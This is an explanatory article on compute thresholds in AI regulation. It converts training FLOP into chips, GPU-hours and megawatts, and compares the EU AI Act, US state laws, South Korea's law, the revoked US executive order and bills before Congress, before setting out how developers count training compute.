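# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and their use to limit the running and copying of models

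## What compute limits measure and why governments use them

A compute limit is a rule that uses an amount of computation to decide how the law treats an AI model or the machines that produce and run it. In this field, "compute" means both computing hardware and the arithmetic it performs. The best-known limit in force is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Act places extra duties on the company that made such a model. In the United States, a 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. California has since put the same threshold into a state law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026. Many other limits exist only as bills or researchers'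 proposals. Some of these go much further and would stop the construction of large data centres or ban the largest computations.

### Training a model and running it

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. During training, a computer runs trillions of tokens through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Developers call the long main stage pre-training. Later stages include fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants. The final parameter values, called weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model.

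Running a model is called inference. The model's weights stay fixed while it produces an answer to a user's prompt, token by token. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but a popular service produces many answers. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives an early example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company produced around 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models of the time were trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in inference. Training one such model therefore took as much computation as producing about 30 trillion tokens, which is less than a year's output. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, running a widely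 used system can take several orders of magnitude more computation than training it.

Rules that cover more than training need to distinguish between copies and instances of a model. A copy is a duplicate of the weights file. An instance is one running session of the model, and a single copy on a server can serve many instances at once. Legal writing sometimes confuses the two. The same article, for example, describes each text generation as using its own copy of the model. This confusion matters because a rule that limited only the number of files would put almost no limit on how much work the model does.

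### Totals and rates

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The total FLOP for a job measures how much computation it took, like the distance a car has travelled. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or group of chips can work, like the car's speed.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of compute as a regulatory measure, gives the example of the A100, an older Nvidia AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week, or 604,800 seconds. Chip makers use "FLOPS" for the rate and much policy writing uses "FLOPs" for the total, so it helps to check which one a number in a legal or technical document refers to.

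### Four quantities a rule can limit

Nearly all existing laws that use compute thresholds count the total compute used in a training run. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and the United Kingdom's non-statutory arrangements, and found no duty in any of them that depends on how much compute is used to run a model.

A rule can instead be based on the capacity, in FLOP/s, of a cluster, a group of chips wired together to work on one job. The American order had a reporting duty based on cluster capacity alongside its training threshold. As Heim and Koessler point out, such a duty applies to anyone who possesses the machines, which they might use to train or run models, so it applies before anyone has trained anything.

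Electrical power, in megawatts, is a cruder stand-in for the same thing. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes certain other laws. The bill covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or operate AI models at scale. It also covers any site with a peak load above 20 megawatts if the equipment can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or uses liquid cooling. These two conditions are presumably meant to exclude large sites full of ordinary computers. The Associated Press thought the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, carried by PBS, 2026).

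The remaining option is to measure the computation used to run models. Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, would prohibit any AI system from using more than 10^20 FLOP/s to generate its output. One option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would instead require companies to spend all of their compute on inference, leaving none for improving their models. No government has adopted either idea.

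### From FLOP to chips, days and megawatts

These quantities convert into one another, given a few assumptions. Take a training run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts most often use as a yardstick. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, with a footnote that the figure halves without "sparsity", a shortcut that skips values set to zero and seldom helps in training. Half of 1,979 trillion is close to 10^15 FLOP/s. No real job reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share they do achieve is their utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run job. The sum then goes as follows:

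- 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour (one chip working for one hour)
- 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million GPU-hours
- 69 million GPU-hours ÷ 2,160 hours (90 days) ≈ 32,000 chips
- 32,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts

The 1.4 kilowatts is an assumption. The chip itself draws up to 700 watts, and the sum allows as much again for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, work with about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt each, which would bring the answer down to 32 megawatts. On the higher figure, the powers of ten that come up most often in this field look like this:

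| Training total (FLOP) | GPU-hours on H100s | Chips needed for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.69 million | 320 | 0.45 MW |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10^27 | 690 million | 320,000 | 450 MW |

Correct conversions from FLOP to GPU-hours can differ by a factor of two because they assume different number formats. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million GPU-hours. He also assumed 40% utilisation, but with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. At $2 per chip-hour, his run costs $69 million, or $104 million with the 50% he adds for bugs and failed jobs. The 16-bit run in the table would cost about $139 million at the same price, before any such allowance.

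Limits on power and capacity also restrict only how fast a developer can compute, so a developer can still reach a large total by running for longer. A site that stays just under 20 megawatts has room for about 14,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26 run in some 200 days. Aguirre concedes that a fixed limit in FLOP/s will catch smaller and smaller clusters as hardware improves, while a fixed limit in megawatts will permit more and more computation.

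### Thresholds and caps

A compute limit can be either a threshold or a cap, whatever quantity it measures. A threshold is a level above which duties begin. A developer can legally cross it but may then have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities or guard the weights against theft. A cap is a level that nobody may exceed.

Proposals for international agreements often contain both thresholds and caps, which Koopmanschap and Barten label "regulated" and "strict". They compared eight proposals and found that four give numbers. The caps on a training run differ by a factor of a thousand. Aaron Scher and colleagues would forbid anything above 10^24 FLOP, Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues anything above 10^25, and both Aguirre and a group around Andrea Miotti anything above 10^27. Three of the four also have a training threshold, each at a hundredth of the cap. The lowest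 cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, so a company could violate that agreement with a run too small to trigger the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

### Why governments chose compute

An AI model has three main ingredients: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which is easy to copy and hard to see, whereas compute needs machines. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) describes compute as detectable, quantifiable and excludable (a supplier can keep someone from having it), and adds that very few companies can make the hardware. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only builder of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest of them.

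Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute to decide which models deserve attention begins with scaling laws, the finding from many experiments that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as its training compute rises. Models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models are more useful to malicious users, and more people rely on them, so their failures can do more harm. Training compute predicts ability less reliably than it predicts error. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, which scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

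Timing matters at least as much, because compute can be estimated before training begins. A developer can calculate it from the planned model size and amount of data, and will do so anyway because the run may occupy tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can therefore attach duties to the training itself, such as security measures that protect the weights from theft during the run. By contrast, capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and the number of users is unknown until after release.

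The cost of computation also rises roughly in proportion to the amount used, so a high threshold applies to companies that can afford lawyers and testing teams and exempts universities and small firms.

Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a declared total without reading the customer's code or data. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the US and the UK have so far all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

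Their claim that compute is hard to game holds up less well now. They argue that a developer can raise a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing the model much, whereas cutting the training compute makes the model worse. That is true for a given training method, but methods improve. Developers also now get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) predicted that this shift could "derail" training thresholds if it went far enough.

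### A first filter

Even defenders of compute thresholds don't claim that training compute measures risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk. Every link is imperfect, and the last depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can absorb an attack. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and conclude that a compute threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of those models then determine which safeguards each one needs, and a developer can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

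Regulators in other fields also use easily measured thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create. The user count determines which platforms must make this assessment, and exceeding it doesn't in itself show that a platform is dangerous.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) places compute thresholds at one end of a scale, as the furthest from what regulators care about but the easiest to measure. At the other end, a risk threshold states how much harm, at what probability, is too much. This is the ideal test, but it is unreliable at present because nobody can estimate such probabilities well. Capability thresholds, which name things a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards, fall in between.

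Researchers disagree about whether governments should use compute thresholds. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), some favour them if governments design them well, some would accept them only in combination with measures more closely tied to risk, and others, notably the computer scientist Sara Hooker, would avoid them because they are poor proxies for risk.

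Caps are harder to defend on these grounds because they ban a model without a closer look. Heim and Koessler want crude measures to trigger only light duties, and they generally accept compute as the sole test only where the threshold is so high that it affects a handful of rich companies. Aguirre agrees that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, but he still wants a cap because he thinks rival states will only trust a ban whose terms are unambiguous and open to inspection. Much of the dispute is about what happens when a rule catches a harmless model. Under a threshold, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, while under a cap nobody may build the model. Aguirre accepts that loss because he believes the alternative could be a machine that no one can control.

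## What the laws in force and the main bills say

No legislature has yet enacted a cap on training compute. The limits in force in December 2026 are all thresholds that trigger duties for developers. South Korea and California both set theirs at 10^26 FLOP, as does New York, whose law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The laws differ much more in the duties they impose than in the numbers they use, and also in the extra conditions, usually financial, that determine which developers have those duties.

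### The European Union

The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that put them on the market. Providers must in general write technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models that pose systemic risk, Article 55 adds a second tier, meant to address large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, assess and reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them against intruders.

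A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that it does once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act's text as at 27 July 2026. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore still be subject to the upper tier's duties.

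Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that they will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. They usually learn that they will cross it before they do. A company with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If it has planned a 60-day run, it knows on the first day that it will cross the threshold, so its notice is due about two weeks before it does. Providers can know this early because they allocate the compute in advance, according to a recital cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

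When notifying the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model goes into the upper tier, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The Commission may also designate a model that it discovers itself, even if the provider has not reported it, according to the text of Article 52 reproduced by Hannes Snellman.

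The Act sets no compute threshold for calling a model "general-purpose". The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give an indicative one of more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the category even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it performs one narrow task. On the H100 figures used earlier, 10^23 FLOP is about 69,000 GPU-hours, or $139,000 at $2 an hour, so the lower tier includes models that are relatively cheap to train. The guidelines also use a compute fraction to decide when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

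These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

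The Commission has not changed the 10^25 threshold, although Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can amend the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. In 2025 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would brief member states on a plan to update the threshold at a meeting on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher number. The following April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex that the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that entered into force in July 2026, postponed other parts of the AI Act but did not change the threshold. That fits MLex's earlier report that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification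 of EU digital rules. In late November the Commission's website still showed 10^25.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, partly because it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people use them. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on compute providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, whereas SB 53 regulates only developers. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law and does not require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

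The statutory text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. "Foundation model" is close to the EU's "general-purpose model" and means a model with broad training data, general output and many possible tasks. Anyone who has started training a frontier model is a "frontier developer" if they have used or intend to use that much compute, so the law can apply to a company before its training run passes the threshold.

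Every frontier developer must publish a report on a new model when it releases it, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Only large developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praised it for sparing smaller companies unnecessary burdens.

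According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opposition to the bill. It also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

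New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, went through a similar narrowing. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended version keeps 10^26 but replaces the cost test with the $500 million revenue threshold. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much tighter deadline than California's. The top penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the regime. CSIS notes that the RAISE Act, unlike most comparable frameworks, has no whistleblower protections.

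Illinois's SB 315 also uses a threshold of 10^26. The legislature had passed the bill, but the governor had not yet signed it, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the California and New York laws. By July, a congressional summary listed it with those two as a closely related state statute. None of the three states applies a revenue test to its basic category of frontier developer, so a start-up with almost no sales enters that category as soon as it begins a large enough training run.

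### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mostly promotes the country's AI industry, but it also imposes safety and transparency duties. The Act leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced techniques of its day, and its risks must widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The company responsible must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

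The penalties are small. A company that ignores the ministry's order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised to impose no fines during a grace period of at least a year. A 10^26 run on rented H100s costs about $139 million, some 7,000 times the maximum fine. In practice, the pressure to comply must come from the ministry's orders and from publicity.

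### The revoked American order

The number 10^26 entered American law through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. It was meant to give officials early knowledge of very powerful models and of the sites that could produce them. It had three compute lines:

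- 10^26 integer or floating-point operations for training any model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster in one data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second

Companies that trained models above the first or second threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. Owners of clusters above the third had to report the clusters' location and computing power. These provisions did not prohibit anyone from training or releasing a model.

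The biological threshold was a thousandth of the general one because the drafters worried about tools that could help design a pathogen, and these specialised models need far less compute than a chatbot. It would have applied to training runs costing about as much as a researcher's annual salary. The cluster threshold matches the general training threshold quite well. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, 100,000 H100s reach the cluster threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s and need about 140 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, they complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. But the order didn't specify a number format, so an owner who used the H100's 8-bit rate would have reached the threshold with about 50,000 chips.

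The Department of Commerce proposed quarterly reporting under the order in September 2024 but never finished the rule. A lapsed bill from the 2023–24 session of the U.S. Congress defined a "covered data center" by the same 10^20 capacity as the order, and a withdrawn export rule on model weights also used the order's 10^26 threshold. CSIS traces the thresholds in current American legislation back to the order, which is no longer in force.

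### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. It grew out of the broader Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes how that earlier text, a discussion draft from June, combined several bipartisan bills on subjects from fraud to data-centre energy. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees and lists no later vote.

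The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold as 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification. The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a multiplication sign instead of the exponent, so its definition literally covers any foundation model trained with more than 10 × 26, or 260, operations. Courts are unlikely to read it that way, but the sponsors will want to fix the error.

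Above the compute line the bill has three tiers of developer:

- Any frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the past 36 months, must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual independent audit.
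- A very large frontier developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period, must also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The licensed organisation assesses whether the framework itself is good enough. Under the statutory standard, precautions must reduce the risk of catastrophe until the model's expected benefits outweigh it. If the licensed organisation concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

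The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million for most other breaches. The power to suspend doesn't turn the compute threshold into a cap, because the Secretary must find a danger in the particular model.

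A new Under Secretary for AI Security would review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. If better methods made models trained on 10^25 FLOP dangerous, covering them would require a new act of Congress. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, namely transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and incident reporting. According to Trahan's summary, this provision targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

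Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed stricter rules in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit it to a Department of Energy testing programme before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the programme would test for dangers including loss of control, "scheming behavior" and attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would apply regardless of a developer's revenue. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution.

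According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would define a frontier model by its capabilities rather than by a compute threshold, and would give the National Security Agency access to such models for testing. The bill wouldn't require government approval for a release or oblige developers to fix the problems testers find.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes the only prominent American threshold at the EU's level. It would cover developers of models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less compute over time and that a capability threshold may then make more sense.

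In the autumn Anthropic circulated a draft bill, the AEGIS Act, among congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language, in a statement that thezvi reprinted and attacked in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Published accounts don't confirm that the draft includes the framework's 10^25 threshold. Neither the Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* nor the law firm summary in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives a compute threshold for the draft.

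Under the leaked Anthropic draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue the order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* by thezvi, he said that the draft gives the government almost no power to write rules and doesn't require auditors to have a government licence. He thought one possible reason for these limits was that a hostile administration could abuse such powers against a company it disliked.

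The revenue and spending tests matter as much as the compute thresholds. For example, a start-up might train a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP and spend $1.5 billion a year on research but have only $40 million in total revenue. If it offers the model in the EU, the EU presumes systemic risk and applies the full set of duties. In California it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so the framework requirement and the penalty don't apply to it. The FRONTIER Act would also leave it in the lowest tier, because a large developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test. Anthropic's framework requires only one of the two, so it would cover the start-up in full. The EU and Anthropic's framework would also cover a company with $2 billion in AI revenue whose best model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but the texts with a 10^26 threshold would not.

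| Instrument | Training compute | Second condition | Main duties and top penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP | None; the provider can contest the presumption | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security; 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | Over 10^23 FLOP | Generates language, or images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary; same fines | In use as guidance since 2025 |
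| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue for full duties | Framework, reports; $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue for full duties | Framework, 72-hour incident reports; $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | No revenue test for the basic category | Closely related to the California and New York duties | Passed the legislature in 2026 |
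| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Most advanced techniques; wide and serious risk | Risk management, reports to the ministry; 30 million won | In force, with a grace period for fines |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Revenue and spending together set the tier | Reports, audits, outside assessment; $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order | House bill, not enacted |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Over 10^26 operations | None | Federal testing before release; at least $1 million per day | Senate bill, not enacted |
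| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue or research spending | Testing, disclosure, outside evaluation | Company proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | Separate line for clusters, 10^20 per second | Reports to the government | Revoked January 2025 |

### Limits stated in megawatts

Electrical thresholds are older and more common in law than compute thresholds. Legislators wrote most of them to save energy, keep the grid stable and decide who pays for new power lines, without considering dangerous models.

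The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts to report each year on their energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable power. The Commission collects the figures in a European database. The purpose is to make data centres comparable and push them towards efficiency. Operators don't have to declare how many AI chips they have or what their customers compute, so the reports would be of limited help in finding a large training run.

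Texas set a much higher threshold in Senate Bill 6 of 2025, which covers new customers that would draw 75 megawatts or more at a single site. The state's grid operator had received far more requests for power than it considered credible, many of them from developers who had applied in several places for the same project. The law makes large customers pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose duplicate requests. Those connected after 2025 must also be able to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing. A Texas utility could therefore interrupt a training run in an emergency, but only to maintain power for other customers.

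A federal executive order of July 2025 offers faster permits and possible financial support to data-centre projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI. This power threshold gives developers near it a reason to build larger.

The Sanders moratorium bill, with its 20-megawatt line, is the exception among these measures, because it would use power to identify AI data centres and stop their construction. It has not passed, and it too lapses with this Congress. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the four power lines and the old cluster line compare as follows:

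| Rule | Power | H100s at that power | Time to compute 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting | 0.5 MW | 360 | 22 years |
| Sanders bill | 20 MW | 14,000 | 200 days |
| Texas large loads | 75 MW | 54,000 | 54 days |
| Federal permitting order | 100 MW | 71,000 | 41 days |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster line | 140 MW | 100,000 | 29 days |

The EU row is slightly too low because the directive counts only the computing equipment, not the cooling. All the rows also assume a single site full of H100s. Newer chips would finish sooner on the same power.

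## Counting the compute used to train a model

Every training threshold described so far depends on a compute total that the developer calculates. The developer can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or multiply the model's size by the amount of training data. Both calculations are simple, but deciding which computations to include is harder, because modern models learn partly from the output of other models and go through many rounds of training. That decision can determine whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it.

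The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act contain the most detailed official rules. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

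Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024. Meta trained it on 16,384 H100s, according to Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Suppose that the run lasted 70 days at 40% utilisation, with 16-bit numbers:

- 16,384 chips × 989 trillion FLOP/s = 1.62 × 10^19 FLOP/s at peak
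- 1.62 × 10^19 × 0.4 = 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s in practice
- 6.5 × 10^18 × 6.05 million seconds ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP

The 70 days and the 40% utilisation are illustrative assumptions, so this result is not an independent check on the other method. Both are within the normal range, since large runs usually last two to four months and utilisation for language models is usually between 20% and 60%.

Utilisation is often the least certain of the four numbers. The same 70 days would give 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 5.9 × 10^25 at 60%. Llama is above the EU's threshold in all three cases, but smaller models can be closer to a threshold. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours to train on A100s. The Commission assumes a peak of 300 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP, just above its indicative threshold for a general-purpose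 model. At 45% utilisation, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below that threshold.

The peak rate also depends on the number format, since an H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% utilisation. It completes 1.03 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, or 2.05 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. So do Erben and colleagues, who explain that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well even if their formats differ in precision. The developer therefore has to use the peak rate for the format it trained in. Using the 16-bit rate for an 8-bit run would give half the true total.

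Extreme number formats are harder to account for. Some experimental models store each parameter in roughly one bit and replace most multiplications with simple additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that for such models the 6 in the formula below could fall to as little as 0.16, which would reduce the count for a training run from 2 × 10^25 operations to about 5 × 10^23. They get 0.16 by dividing 6 by 38, the ratio of the energy a conventional model uses per operation to the energy these models use. But energy use doesn't measure the number of operations, and the adjustment is hard to reconcile with counting all operations equally.

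### Counting from the model

The second method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. In the forward pass, the computer runs a token through the model to get a prediction. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this takes about 2 operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. This takes two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass. One carries the error back from each layer of the model to the layer before it, and the other finds how much each parameter contributed to the error. Together they add 4 operations per parameter, for a total of 6. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so processing a token takes three times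 as many operations in training as in use.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

If a developer trains a model on the same data several times, every pass counts toward the total compute. The Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens. That makes 10 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

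Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, for example when they add the ability to read images without changing how the model handles text. The computer still carries the error back through the frozen parameters but doesn't calculate changes to them, so each one takes 4 operations per token instead of 6. If a developer freezes 90 billion parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model and trains the other 10 billion, each token takes 420 billion operations instead of 600 billion.

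The short formula leaves out attention, the step that compares each token with the other tokens in the text. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer. Llama's training mostly used passages of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of it used passages of 131,000. A detailed count that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the short formula is only about 6% too low. The gap would be much larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

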